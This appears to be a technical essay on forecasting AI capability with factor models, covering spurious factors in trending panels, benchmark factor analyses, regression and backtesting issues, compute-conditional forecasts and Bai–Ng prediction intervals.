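### Series that only share a trend

In a panel of 40 random walks, each quarter's value is the last one plus a new random step. If the steps are independent across series, the panel has no common factor. Yet Onatski and Wang (2021) proved in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few principal components will account for nearly all the variance in a large panel of this kind.

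The theorem gives exact shares. In a long random walk with its mean subtracted, the variance falls on a series of smooth waves in the proportions $1/\pi^2$, $1/(2\pi)^2$, $1/(3\pi)^2$ and so on, and these add up to 1/6. Factor $k$ therefore accounts for

$$\frac{1/(k\pi)^2}{1/6} = \frac{6}{(k\pi)^2}$$

This is 60.8% for the first factor, 15.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third, or 82.7% for the three together.

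The first wave is half a cosine, running smoothly from one extreme at the start of the sample to the other at the end. It fits so well because random walks change slowly and most finish some way above or below where they began. Those that rose get positive loadings and those that fell get negative ones. A forecaster who saw this factor in AI data would naturally take it for general progress in AI.

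Standardising the series weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In the supplement to *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang derive the limits for standardised random walks, which are about 44%, 18% and 9%.

The theorem describes very large panels, but they don't have to cover many periods. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) extends it to series that behave almost like random walks but drift back towards an average. In simulations of such series with 20 periods and 50 series, the first factor's share typically differed from the theoretical value by about 15% of that value.

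Onatski and Wang recount how the economist Harald Uhlig found this problem in a published analysis of 245 quarterly series. He generated independent series with similar persistence, and the factors he extracted from them explained about as much as the factors from the real data. The match was so close that he at first suspected an error in his code.

AI series are a harder case than random walks because they tend to rise. Suppose 40 unrelated series each rise by 1 unit a quarter on average, with independent quarterly surprises with a standard deviation of 1. Over 20 quarters, the steady rise has a variance of 33.3 and the accumulated surprises add 3.3 on average, so a single rising line accounts for about 91% of the variance. All 40 loadings will be positive, as they would be if one general capability drove all the series.

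The result is even more extreme if growth rates themselves wander. He and Zhang (2023) calculate in *Detecting Spurious Factor Models* that one factor then accounts for 96% of the variance. They also looked at US employment in 58 sectors, where the first factor accounts for about 90%. Their tests could not rule out that the sectors have no genuine factors, although earlier work on similar data had suggested two to four.

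The usual rules for choosing the number of factors don't prevent spurious factors. Hamilton and colleagues simulated 100 independent series, half random walks and half pure noise. With 100 periods, Bai and Ng's criterion always selected at least two factors, although there were none. With 400 periods it always selected three or more, so more data made the error worse. Ordinary parallel analysis has the same weakness, because its simulated noise has no persistence. Uhlig's check avoids this, and a forecaster can copy it by filling the simulated panels with unrelated series that trend and wander as much as the real ones.

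### What the remedies cost with 20 quarters

The simplest remedy is to take differences, and the example panel already uses quarterly changes in logits and logarithms. For the 40 unrelated rising series above, the changes are just the surprises plus a constant, which standardising removes. The first factor's share then falls from over 90% to about 14%, the share expected from noise alone. Onatski and Wang recommend always comparing the analysis in levels with the one in differences. If a factor dominates in levels but disappears in differences, it was probably only a shared trend.

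After differencing, a factor extracted from the standardised changes measures whether progress in a given quarter was faster or slower than usual across the panel. It does not measure the average pace of AI progress, because standardising removes each series' average change. This does not harm the forecast, since the constant in the regression includes the average pace.

However, differencing amplifies measurement noise. If each quarter's value contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the quarterly change has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises only 3.5 points a quarter, or 14 points a year. Differencing also discards any lasting relationship between the levels of the series. For example, benchmark scores may tend to catch up after compute has run ahead of them. The size of the gap would then be useful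 for forecasting, but a panel of changes doesn't contain it.

Using year-on-year changes would reduce the noise but bring back the original problem. Successive year-on-year changes overlap, so they move slowly, and slow-moving series produce false factors even when they are unrelated. Hamilton and colleagues saw this with errors from forecasts made 24 periods ahead, which overlap in the same way. With 100 periods of data, Bai and Ng's criterion selected at least one false factor in 99% of the simulated panels. Relative to the length of the sample, year-on-year changes over 20 quarters overlap nearly as much.

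Detrending subtracts a fitted straight line from each series and keeps all 20 rows. It works if the series are straight lines plus short-lived noise. If they are random walks with drift, long swings around the fitted line remain. By the same kind of calculation as before, the first factor explains 38% of the variance in unrelated random walks after detrending, and the first three explain 66%. Detrending alone is therefore a poor choice for AI levels, whose departures from trend can last for years.

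In 2004, Bai and Ng proposed PANIC (panel analysis of nonstationarity in idiosyncratic and common components), which extracts factors from the differenced series, then adds up the estimated changes to recover each factor's level. The analyst can then test separately whether the factor and the leftover part of each series wander without limit. PANIC is useful when the analyst needs the level, but if the errors in the estimated changes are independent, the error in the level after 19 quarters is 4.4 times as large as the error in a single change. Tests for wandering also have little power with so few observations. A forecast that uses only the changes doesn't need the adding-up step, and without that step PANIC is the same as principal components on differences.

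Another alternative, from Hamilton and colleagues, is to forecast each series from its own past and apply principal components to the forecast errors. This avoids having to decide series by series whether to difference. For quarterly data they suggest forecasting eight quarters ahead from four past values, but they recommend this only for samples of about 50 years. With 20 quarters of data, it would leave nine usable quarters to estimate five coefficients for every series. Forecasting one period ahead is more practical, and it never produced a false factor in their simulations with 100 periods, though single unusual quarters affect it more.

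| Remedy | Usable quarters out of 20 | Main weakness with AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly changes | 19 | More measurement noise; no information about gaps between levels |
| Subtracting a straight line | 20 | Unrelated wandering still looks like a factor |
| PANIC | 19 | Errors accumulate in the factor's level |
| Errors from forecasts one quarter ahead, using four past values | 16 | Five coefficients per series |
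| Errors from forecasts eight quarters ahead, using four past values | 9 | Too few quarters |

Quarterly changes are the most sensible default for extracting the factors. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020), in *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, argue that differencing first may be suitable even for stationary or nearly stationary series, because mild persistence in a small part of a large panel can be enough to produce spurious relationships.

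Differencing once won't prevent a false common factor if the growth rates themselves have trends. If progress on every benchmark sped up over the five years for unrelated reasons, the changes would all trend upwards, and the first factor extracted from them would be false. With 20 quarters of data, it would be very hard to distinguish this from a real common acceleration.

### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

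The trend problem also affects published factor analyses of AI benchmarks, but in a different form because their data have one row per model. Newer models score higher on almost everything, so two benchmarks can appear related because both scores rise with release date.

Zhu measures how much this matters using a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Each of its 548 rows is a configuration, meaning one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu kept. Four of the benchmarks imitate practical work, such as professional tasks, command-line work and banking procedures. The other eight test abilities such as science knowledge, scientific coding, handling long documents and following instructions.

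The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance in these scores. Zhu's main results use factor analysis, a related method that sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark and divides only the variance the benchmarks have in common. With three factors extracted, the first accounts for 74.5% of this common variance.

Release date predicts about half of the variation in that first factor ($R^2$ = 0.505). Zhu then regressed every benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, which includes zero. With only one row per model (89 rows), the drop was 24.1 points. Time probably explains part of the dominant factor, but this sample is too small to determine how much. Because newer models are usually better, the adjustment removes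 genuine improvement along with any artefact.

Zhu tested held-out prediction by removing each of the four practical benchmarks in turn, summarising the other eleven, and predicting the missing scores for models left out of the fitting. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time, so no held-out score could influence them.

With ridge regression, a simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error left by the average. The gain was similar for elastic net, another linear method. With tree-based methods, three factors increased the mean squared error, by 0.23 for a random forest and 0.18 for gradient boosting.

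The linear result deserves more weight because the linear methods already predicted better, and tree methods need more than 96 rows to use several inputs well. Even so, a benefit that depends on the choice of method is a weak reason to use a complicated model. The gain also wasn't limited to practical work, since three factors predicted the eight other benchmarks slightly better too. The simple average did much better than the first of the three factors, which explained only 11% of the variance when used alone. A forecaster who wants a single index therefore shouldn't assume that the first factor from a larger solution will work as one.

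The rules for choosing the number of factors gave different answers here, as they did in the invented panel. Parallel analysis kept one factor because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that noise could produce. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters, selected four. In the linear prediction test, four factors reduced the error by 0.058, compared with 0.037 for three, although Zhu's stricter rule would have kept only the first.

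Other studies find a similar dominant factor but differ on what accompanies it. Zhu reports that Ryan Kearns, in a 2026 Oxford thesis, found a single factor that explained 72% of the common variance on an older leaderboard of open models. The factor tracked the number of parameters, and adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu also reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance. Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors in small tables, so the difference between eight factors and one may be due as much to the rule as to the models.

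In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half the variance in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second is borderline under parallel analysis. Models score high on it when they do well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This component appears to reflect Anthropic's priorities, which is a reason to expect it to change when they do.

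The article also gives two explanations for the dominant component. One is that a single underlying ability governs performance on many kinds of task. The other is that the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. But if the second explanation is right and companies begin to concentrate on a few skills, the series will stop moving together, and the factor a forecaster estimated from past data will lose its meaning.

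### Factors across models and factors across time

These studies can't show how strong the factor in a quarterly panel will be, because a factor across models can exist without a factor across time, and vice versa. A factor across models means that a model that scores high on one benchmark tends to score high on the others. A factor across time, in a panel of changes, means that progress on different benchmarks tends to be fast in the same quarters.

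Suppose two of the unrelated rising series are the best scores on a coding test and a mathematics test. If one model comes out each quarter and matches both scores, the correlation between the tests across the 20 models will be about 0.91, but the correlation between their quarterly gains will be zero. A factor analysis of the models' scores would therefore produce one dominant general capability factor, while a diffusion index built from the quarterly gains would have no common factor to extract.

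Zhu's adjustment for release date narrows the gap between the two kinds of factor but doesn't close it. The remaining variation is mostly between models of about the same age, for example between large and small models or between high and low reasoning settings. These differences largely disappear from a quarterly panel of frontier series, so having 96 configurations doesn't make up for having only 20 quarters.

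The model tables are still useful for designing the panel, because they show which benchmarks tend to reflect the same company's strengths and where to expect correlated errors as a result. They also suggest that a second or third factor is worth testing even if parallel analysis keeps only one. But the loadings must be estimated from the quarterly data, which the example panel assumes contain one genuine factor.

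## Fitting the forecast equation and testing it against a simple trend

Once the forecaster has a value of the factor for each quarter, they can fit the forecast equation with one ordinary regression. The difficulty is that 20 quarters yield few observations, and these overlap. A straight line through past progress needs much less data, so the factor is worth using only if it forecasts better than the line.

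### The direct regression

With a four-quarter horizon, each row of the regression pairs the factor in one quarter with the rise in the ECI over the next four quarters.

| Row | Quarter of the factor | Quarters covered by the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| 16 | 16 | 17 to 20 |
| Forecast | 20 | 21 to 24 |

The example panel therefore gives 16 rows. Quarters 17 to 20 help estimate the factor but not its coefficient, because their outcomes are still incomplete.

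The regression can also include lags, which are earlier values of the factor or the target. The forecaster can't use the previous row's outcome, as an ordinary autoregression would, because at quarter 20 the outcome of row 19 won't be known for another three quarters. The forecaster can instead use the rise over the past four quarters, although this loses three rows if the index has no earlier history. Using the latest quarter's gain loses no rows, but that gain depends heavily on release dates.

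Adding a lag of the factor makes sense if models come out some time after their inputs change, but this panel can support about one extra lag at most. The constant, the factor and the past rise already require estimating three coefficients from 16 rows. At that sample size, the Bayesian information criterion favors another term only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 16%, and even a useless term will sometimes do that by chance.

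A forecaster could also skip the factors and regress the target on all 40 series. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution when there are more predictors than rows, so the forecaster would need a method such as ridge regression. *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings* (2025) compares principal components with two methods of this kind when the factors drive only a modest part of the panel. Those two methods can converge on the right forecast more slowly as the panel grows.

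### Forecasting the factor forward instead

The regression above is called direct because it predicts next year's outcome from today's factor in one step. An iterated forecast instead predicts next quarter's factor from this quarter's, uses that prediction to predict the quarter after, and so on.

Suppose the factor halves each quarter, and each unit of it adds 2.13 points to the following quarter's gain. From today's value of 1.5, the factor contributes 3.2, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 points to the next four quarters, or 6 points in total. The direct regression gives the same total by multiplying 1.5 by its coefficient of 4.

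The iterated and direct forecasts agree here because the one-quarter model is exactly right. When it is, the iterated forecast usually uses the data more efficiently, because it is estimated from 19 one-quarter steps whose errors don't overlap. But an error in the persistence estimate compounds. With 19 steps, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.2, so it could easily be 0.7 instead of 0.5, which would make the contribution 8.1 points. The example uses the direct regression because it makes no assumption about how the factor evolves and because Bai and Ng's interval theory applies to it.

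### What the overlap does

An unexpectedly strong model released in quarter 4 will push up the errors in rows 1, 2 and 3. If the quarterly shocks are independent and equally large, the errors in neighbouring rows have a correlation of 0.75, the same as the outcomes. The correlation falls to 0.5 for rows two apart, 0.25 for rows three apart, and zero beyond that.

The overlap doesn't by itself bias the coefficients, and it doesn't affect the precision of all of them equally. In a long sample, the true standard error exceeds the usual one by the factor

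$$\sqrt{1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{3}\rho_x(j)\,\rho_\varepsilon(j)}$$

where $\rho_\varepsilon(j)$ is the correlation between errors $j$ rows apart and $\rho_x(j)$ is the same for the predictor. The damage therefore depends on how slowly the predictor moves.

| Predictor | True standard error divided by the usual one |
|---|---|
| Factor with no persistence | 1.0 |
| Factor that keeps half its value each quarter | 1.4 |
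| Past four-quarter rise | 1.7 |
| Constant | 2.0 |

The constant suffers most, and it carries the average pace of progress.

It is better to keep all 16 rows and correct the standard errors for the overlap. Keeping only every fourth row would remove the overlap but leave only four rows to estimate three coefficients. The usual correction, by Newey and West, estimates the correlations from the residuals. It tends to correct too little in samples this short, which is one reason to consider a bootstrap that resamples blocks of neighbouring quarters.

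One advantage of adding up four quarters is that a single extreme quarter will distort a four-quarter outcome less than a one-quarter outcome, although it will distort four rows. Hamilton and colleagues show that if the shocks are independent, the excess kurtosis of their sum (a measure of how prone it is to extreme values) falls in proportion to the number of periods. In their example, a tenth of the periods have shocks five times as large as the rest. An error of more than four standard deviations then has a probability of 1.4% for a single period but 0.1% for a sum of twelve.

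### The line to beat

A straight line through the ECI predicts the same rise every year, which is equivalent to keeping only the constant in the regression.

The example equation had a constant of 5 and a coefficient of 0.5 on the past rise, which implies an average rise of 10 points a year. Its forecast of 17 points is the sum of that average, 1 point because last year's rise was 2 points above average, and 6 points from the factor, whose contribution is the only reason to assemble the 40 series.

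The simple trend can be calculated in two ways. One adds the average rise to the latest value of the index, and the other extends a line fitted to all past values. If the average rise is 10 points and the index is 3 points above the fitted line, the first method forecasts a rise of 10 points and the second a rise of 7. The first is better if the gap reflects lasting progress, and the second if it reflects one model's lucky score. The forecaster should choose between them before seeing which is easier to beat.

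A factor that is truly related to future progress can still make forecasts worse, because estimating its coefficient adds error. Including the factor improves forecasts on average only if its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of the estimate. With a future shock of 4 points, 16 rows and a factor that keeps half its value each quarter, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The example's coefficient of 4 is well above that, but a true coefficient of 1 is below it, so including the factor would make forecasts worse on average.

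It is hard to backtest the forecast equation against a simple trend with so little data. If the first forecast comes at quarter 12, the regression has at most eight rows with known outcomes. The forecaster can check only five forecasts, made in quarters 12 to 16. Their outcomes cover only two separate years, so a win for either method could easily be luck.

The test is even less informative when the factor is nearly a straight line. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that release date explained more than 91% of the variation in the first principal component of benchmark scores among frontier models. If a regression included both time and a factor that close to a line, the standard error on the factor would be at least 3.3 times as large as without the time trend. If it included only the factor, the factor would act as a proxy for time, and the forecast would be nearly the same as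 the simple trend. Extracting the factor from quarterly changes largely avoids this problem, but it also removes the trend that made the factor look like a strong predictor.

### How factor forecasts have done in economics

Economists can make the same comparison using decades of data, and the result depends on the period. Stock and Watson's first results for industrial production were strong, but in their 2006 comparison the factor model's advantage shrank over the second half of the test period. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) reports that factor models generally forecast better during the pandemic than a large model in which the variables predict one another directly.

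*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) provides the most demanding recent test. At every date it uses only the figures a forecaster would have had then, before later revisions. This matters because, according to the paper, revisions to GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate. Its small neural network, with one million parameters, beat a simple autoregression for about 80% of the combinations of series and horizon and also outperformed the benchmark dynamic factor model.

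Factor models are therefore no longer the best available method on that dataset. They still contributed to the result, because Carriero and colleagues trained the network partly on data simulated from factor models. For AI, the record suggests treating the factor regression as one candidate method among several, and not assuming that if it forecasts best in 2024 it will also do so in 2027.

### Whether compute and investment lead capability

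The best reason to include compute and investment is that they might move before benchmark scores do, but showing that they all rise together doesn't establish this. If the logarithm of compute grows along a perfectly straight line, last year's value differs from this year's by a constant, so a regression on either fits equally well and we can't tell from the data how long the lag is, or whether there is one.

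The evidence has to come from departures from the trend. Past changes in compute should predict later changes in capability, even after controlling for capability's own past. The relationship should be strongest at a plausible delay, such as the time needed to install chips, train a model and release it. The strongest evidence would be a few episodes in which compute growth sped up or slowed down and capability followed, or companies that expanded at different times and improved in the same order.

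Only a strong relationship would be detectable in the example panel. With about 19 pairs of quarterly changes, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.46 to differ significantly from zero at the 95% level. A forecaster who tries five different lags and reports the best has almost a one-in-four chance of finding such a correlation between unrelated series.

A series can also lead capability without causing it. Company executives see the results of unreleased models and may order more data centres because of them. Investment would then rise before public benchmark scores and help forecast them, but limiting investment would not necessarily slow capability by the amount the regression implies.

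### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

The closest work in AI to a diffusion-index forecast is the study by Pimpale and colleagues. They compared six methods for predicting the scores of the best models, rather than average ones, using 38 models with scores on six benchmarks from a public leaderboard of open models.

Each of the six methods starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for models trained on more data than is efficient for their size. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly from this input with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then predict the score from that measure with an S-shaped curve. The measure is either the first principal component of the other benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

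They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups in turn, each time fitting it on all the earlier groups. The component never included the benchmark they were predicting or any data from after the fitting period. The typical errors for frontier models, as fractions of a full score, were as follows.

| Step in between | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
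|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| First principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Going through the component cut the error from 12.5 to 8.2 percentage points. This looks like support for factor methods, and in one sense it is. But the component in this method is itself a forecast from release date. If $x$ is the date, $z$ the component and $\sigma$ the S-shaped curve, the two steps combine into one:

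$$z = cx + d, \qquad \sigma(ez + f) = \sigma\big(ec\,x + (ed + f)\big)$$

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve in the release date, which is also what the one-step method fits. The intermediate step only improves the estimates of the curve's slope and position, because it pools several benchmarks and fits the second stage on all the models, not just the frontier ones. It adds no new information about the future. A diffusion index would use today's investment and compute to predict next year's scores, so its forecasts, unlike this method's, could depart from the trend before the scores did.

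The compute column is closer to a leading indicator, but it is not a real forecast either, because the test used the later models' actual training compute. Even with that advantage, the best compute method did worse than the best date method. The comparison is rough because the frontier models by date are not necessarily the frontier models by compute, and there were few of either. Some test windows were also only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year ahead.

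### What happened by January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for three harder benchmarks. They predicted Elo rating from release date, then score from Elo rating, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. They made one set of forecasts for models running in a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files) and another for the best publicly known setups.

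SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, Cybench has security competition tasks, and RE-Bench has machine learning research problems on which human experts score 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results at the end of 2025 and the median predictions from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best setups | Best result | Survey median |
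|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 | 1.1 |

The forecast for the best setups was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey's errors were similar in size and in the same directions. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right and the trend was far too low. However, that result covers only five of the seven tasks, and the trend was based on data from a team that had put little effort into improving its scaffold.

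The 80.9% is the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. Forecasts commonly overestimated progress on this benchmark. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

The simple-scaffold forecast of 54% missed by much more, about 23 points. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% when the benchmark's own team ran every model with the same minimal program. That program differs from the forecasters' scaffold, and it has changed enough between versions that SWE-bench warns against comparing some of the results. But the difference in scaffolds is unlikely to explain most of the miss. When the forecasters collected their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best one.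 A year later, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds was only about 4 points. Newer models could do much of what older ones had needed elaborate scaffolds to do, and a trend fitted to the older models could not capture that change. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative.

They also forecast that the best setups would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and that the simple scaffold would reach 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows ten models scoring 92% or more in a minimal scaffold by 1 September 2026, with Claude Opus 5 at 97%. The best setups reached 90% within the forecast interval, but the forecast date for the simple scaffold was at least 16 months too late.

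By then the benchmark had become a poor measure of coding ability. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The models OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes, so they had probably seen them in training. A score of 97% is hard to interpret because some of the flawed problems are nearly impossible to solve without knowing what the tests require.

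Changes in measurement can affect the target in other ways too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a scaffold upgrade in February 2026 significantly raised the scores of the models Epoch re-tested. A panel that combined scores from before and after the upgrade would show a sudden rise caused by the scaffold.

### Forecasts that assume a path for compute

The diffusion-index forecast uses only what is known today, whereas Whitfill and colleagues ask how METR's time horizon would grow if computing power followed a particular path.

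Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and the algorithms improve as companies spend compute on experiments. When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency ends up growing in proportion to it. Together with the observation that both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, this gives a simple rule:

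$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute growth halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A time horizon of one month at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

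The past ratio can't establish that compute drives the time horizon, since both series are nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The study therefore also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single slope between the logarithms of compute and time horizon fitted all 30 data points well, with an $R^2$ of 0.906, or 0.949 after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. This is better evidence of cause and effect than two parallel trends, but it isn't evidence about timing, because it compares models of different sizes rather than changes from one quarter to the next. The theory assumes no delay between obtaining compute and deploying a model.

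Some evidence also suggests that returns to compute diminish at the high end. Allowing for this lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. The model also assumes that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more compute. If that assumption is wrong, a compute slowdown will cause a shorter delay than the forecast suggests.

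The interval around a conditional forecast leaves out uncertainty about the condition. (The "conditional mean" in the forecast equation is different, because it depends only on today's information and not on an assumed future.) For a variable $y$ and a compute path $C$, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid C)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid C])$$

A conditional interval accounts for the variance of $y$ given one chosen path, while an unconditional interval must also account for the second term, the spread of forecasts across possible paths.

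Suppose each doubling of compute doubles the time horizon, and a forecaster expects five doublings of compute over three years. If everything apart from compute adds an error with a standard deviation of one doubling, the 95% interval conditional on that compute path runs from 3.0 to 7.0 doublings, or about 8-fold to 125-fold growth. If the number of compute doublings is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the unconditional interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 doublings, or about 3-fold to 370-fold growth.

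Whitfill and colleagues give no interval for their projected path, but their estimate of algorithmic progress suggests that even the conditional interval would be wide. They estimate a 3.5-fold improvement a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

A conditional forecast also needs a different test, because a large error in the projected 2030 time horizon could come from a wrong estimate of the link between compute and capability or from OpenAI buying a different amount of compute than assumed. To test the link, the forecaster has to put the compute OpenAI actually used into the equation as fitted in 2025 and compare the result with the actual time horizon.

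## Calculating the forecast interval

An interval for next year's rise in the ECI has to allow for the future shock, the error in the regression coefficients and the error in the latest value of the factor. Bai and Ng derived a variance for the last two errors and showed that, in large panels, it is the sum of a separate term for each.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Let $T$ be the latest quarter, and let hats mark estimates. The forecast is $\hat y = \hat\alpha'\hat F_T + \hat\beta' W_T$, and the conditional mean it tries to hit is $m = \alpha' F_T + \beta' W_T$. Adding and subtracting $\alpha'\hat F_T$ gives

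$$\hat y - m = \underbrace{(\hat\alpha-\alpha)'\hat F_T + (\hat\beta-\beta)'W_T}_{\text{coefficient part}} + \underbrace{\alpha'(\hat F_T - F_T)}_{\text{factor part}}$$

This is exact, with no leftover term for the two errors multiplied together. Suppose the true factor is 1.2 and its true coefficient 3.5, while the estimates are 1.5 and 4. The factor's contribution should have been 4.2 points, and the forecast gives it 6. Of the 1.8 points of error, 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 comes from the coefficient and 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 from the factor. (The true values here are on the same scale and rotation as the estimates. Bai and Ng use the matrix $H$ to put them there.)

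The coefficient part is the same as in any regression. Put the factor and the observed variables in one list, $\hat z_T$, and their coefficients in another, $\hat\delta$. The variance of the coefficient part is then $\hat z_T'\,\mathrm{Avar}(\hat\delta)\,\hat z_T/T$, where $\mathrm{Avar}$ is a variance rescaled so that it settles down to a constant as the sample grows. If the regression has only a constant and one standardised factor, and the shocks are independent with equal variance $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$, this simplifies to

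$$\frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon\,(1+F_T^2)}{T}$$

Error in the estimated coefficients adds more to the forecast variance when the factor is further from its average. At $F_T = 0$, only the error in the constant contributes. At $F_T^2 = 3$, the variance from coefficient error is four times as large.

Given the loadings, principal components estimates the latest factor by regressing that quarter's 40 values on the 40 loadings, so the sample size for the factor part is the number of series $N$, not the number of quarters. If every series has the same loading $\lambda$ and independent noise with variance $\sigma^2_e$, the variance of the estimated factor is about $\sigma^2_e/(N\lambda^2)$. Multiplying by $\alpha^2$ converts it into units of the target.

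The two variances add because the errors have different sources. The coefficient part comes from shocks to the target in past quarters, and the factor part comes from the idiosyncratic errors of the panel series in the latest quarter. The theory assumes that the shocks and the idiosyncratic errors are independent. In a small panel the two parts are still not fully independent, because the regression also uses estimated factors from past quarters. The errors in those factors become negligible as the panel grows, which is why Bai and Ng prove only that the two parts are asymptotically independent. An AI panel can also violate the independence assumption itself, for example if one leaked benchmark enters both the panel and the index.

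The variance of the estimated conditional mean is therefore

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat y) = \frac{1}{T}\,\hat z_T'\,\mathrm{Avar}(\hat\delta)\,\hat z_T + \frac{1}{N}\,\hat\alpha'\,\mathrm{Avar}(\hat F_T)\,\hat\alpha$$

and the 95% intervals are

$$\text{conditional mean: } \hat y \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(\hat y)}, \qquad \text{outcome: } \hat y \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_\varepsilon + \mathrm{var}(\hat y)}$$

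The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is easier to justify for the conditional mean than for the outcome. The errors in estimating the mean are averages over many quarters or many series, and averages tend towards a normal distribution. The outcome also contains a single shock, which isn't averaged with anything, so its interval is right only if the shocks themselves are normal. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts* shows in simulations that when they aren't, the standard interval for an ordinary regression can fail even more badly in large samples than in small ones. Gonçalves, Perron and Djogbenou (2017), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Factor Models*, developed a bootstrap to relax the normality assumption.

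### When the factor error becomes negligible

Bai and Ng's theorems describe the limit as the numbers of series and periods both grow. Each condition therefore requires some ratio to shrink towards zero, and none gives a cut-off for a panel of a particular size.

| Ratio that must shrink | What it justifies | Value with 40 series and 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt T/N$ | Treating the factors as known when computing standard errors for the coefficients | 0.11 |
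| $\sqrt N/T$ | Using a normal distribution for the estimated factor | 0.32 |
| $T/N$ | Leaving factor error out of the interval for the conditional mean | 0.50 |

The condition for the coefficients is the easiest to meet. Each quarter's factor estimate has its own error, but over many quarters these errors largely cancel in the regression, leaving an error of order $1/N$ in a panel with fewer series than periods. The ordinary sampling error of a coefficient is of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the remaining error is negligible by comparison if $\sqrt T/N$ goes to zero. If the ratio converges to a positive number, the coefficients are biased, as *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (2025) notes in its summary of the literature.

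This result is more favourable than the usual one for regressions on estimated variables. In the case that the economist Adrian Pagan analysed in 1984, a first regression produces the variable and a second one uses it. The errors from the first stage shrink only as fast as those from the second, so they never become negligible. In a factor model, the forecaster has to estimate a separate value for every period. With a single series, this would make the problem much worse, but having many series in each period makes the estimates accurate enough to avoid it.

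The conditional mean needs the stricter condition because it depends on the factor in one particular quarter, and errors from other quarters can't cancel that quarter's error. With one factor and the simplified formulas above, the ratio of the two variances is

$$\frac{\text{factor part}}{\text{coefficient part}} = \frac{T}{N}\times\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2_e/\lambda^2}{\sigma^2_\varepsilon(1+F_T^2)}$$

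A panel can meet the first condition without meeting the stricter one. With 1,000 series over 10,000 periods, $\sqrt T/N$ is 0.1, so the forecaster can treat the factors as known when doing inference on the coefficients. But $T/N$ is 10, so error in estimating the factors may well be the larger source of error in the conditional mean.

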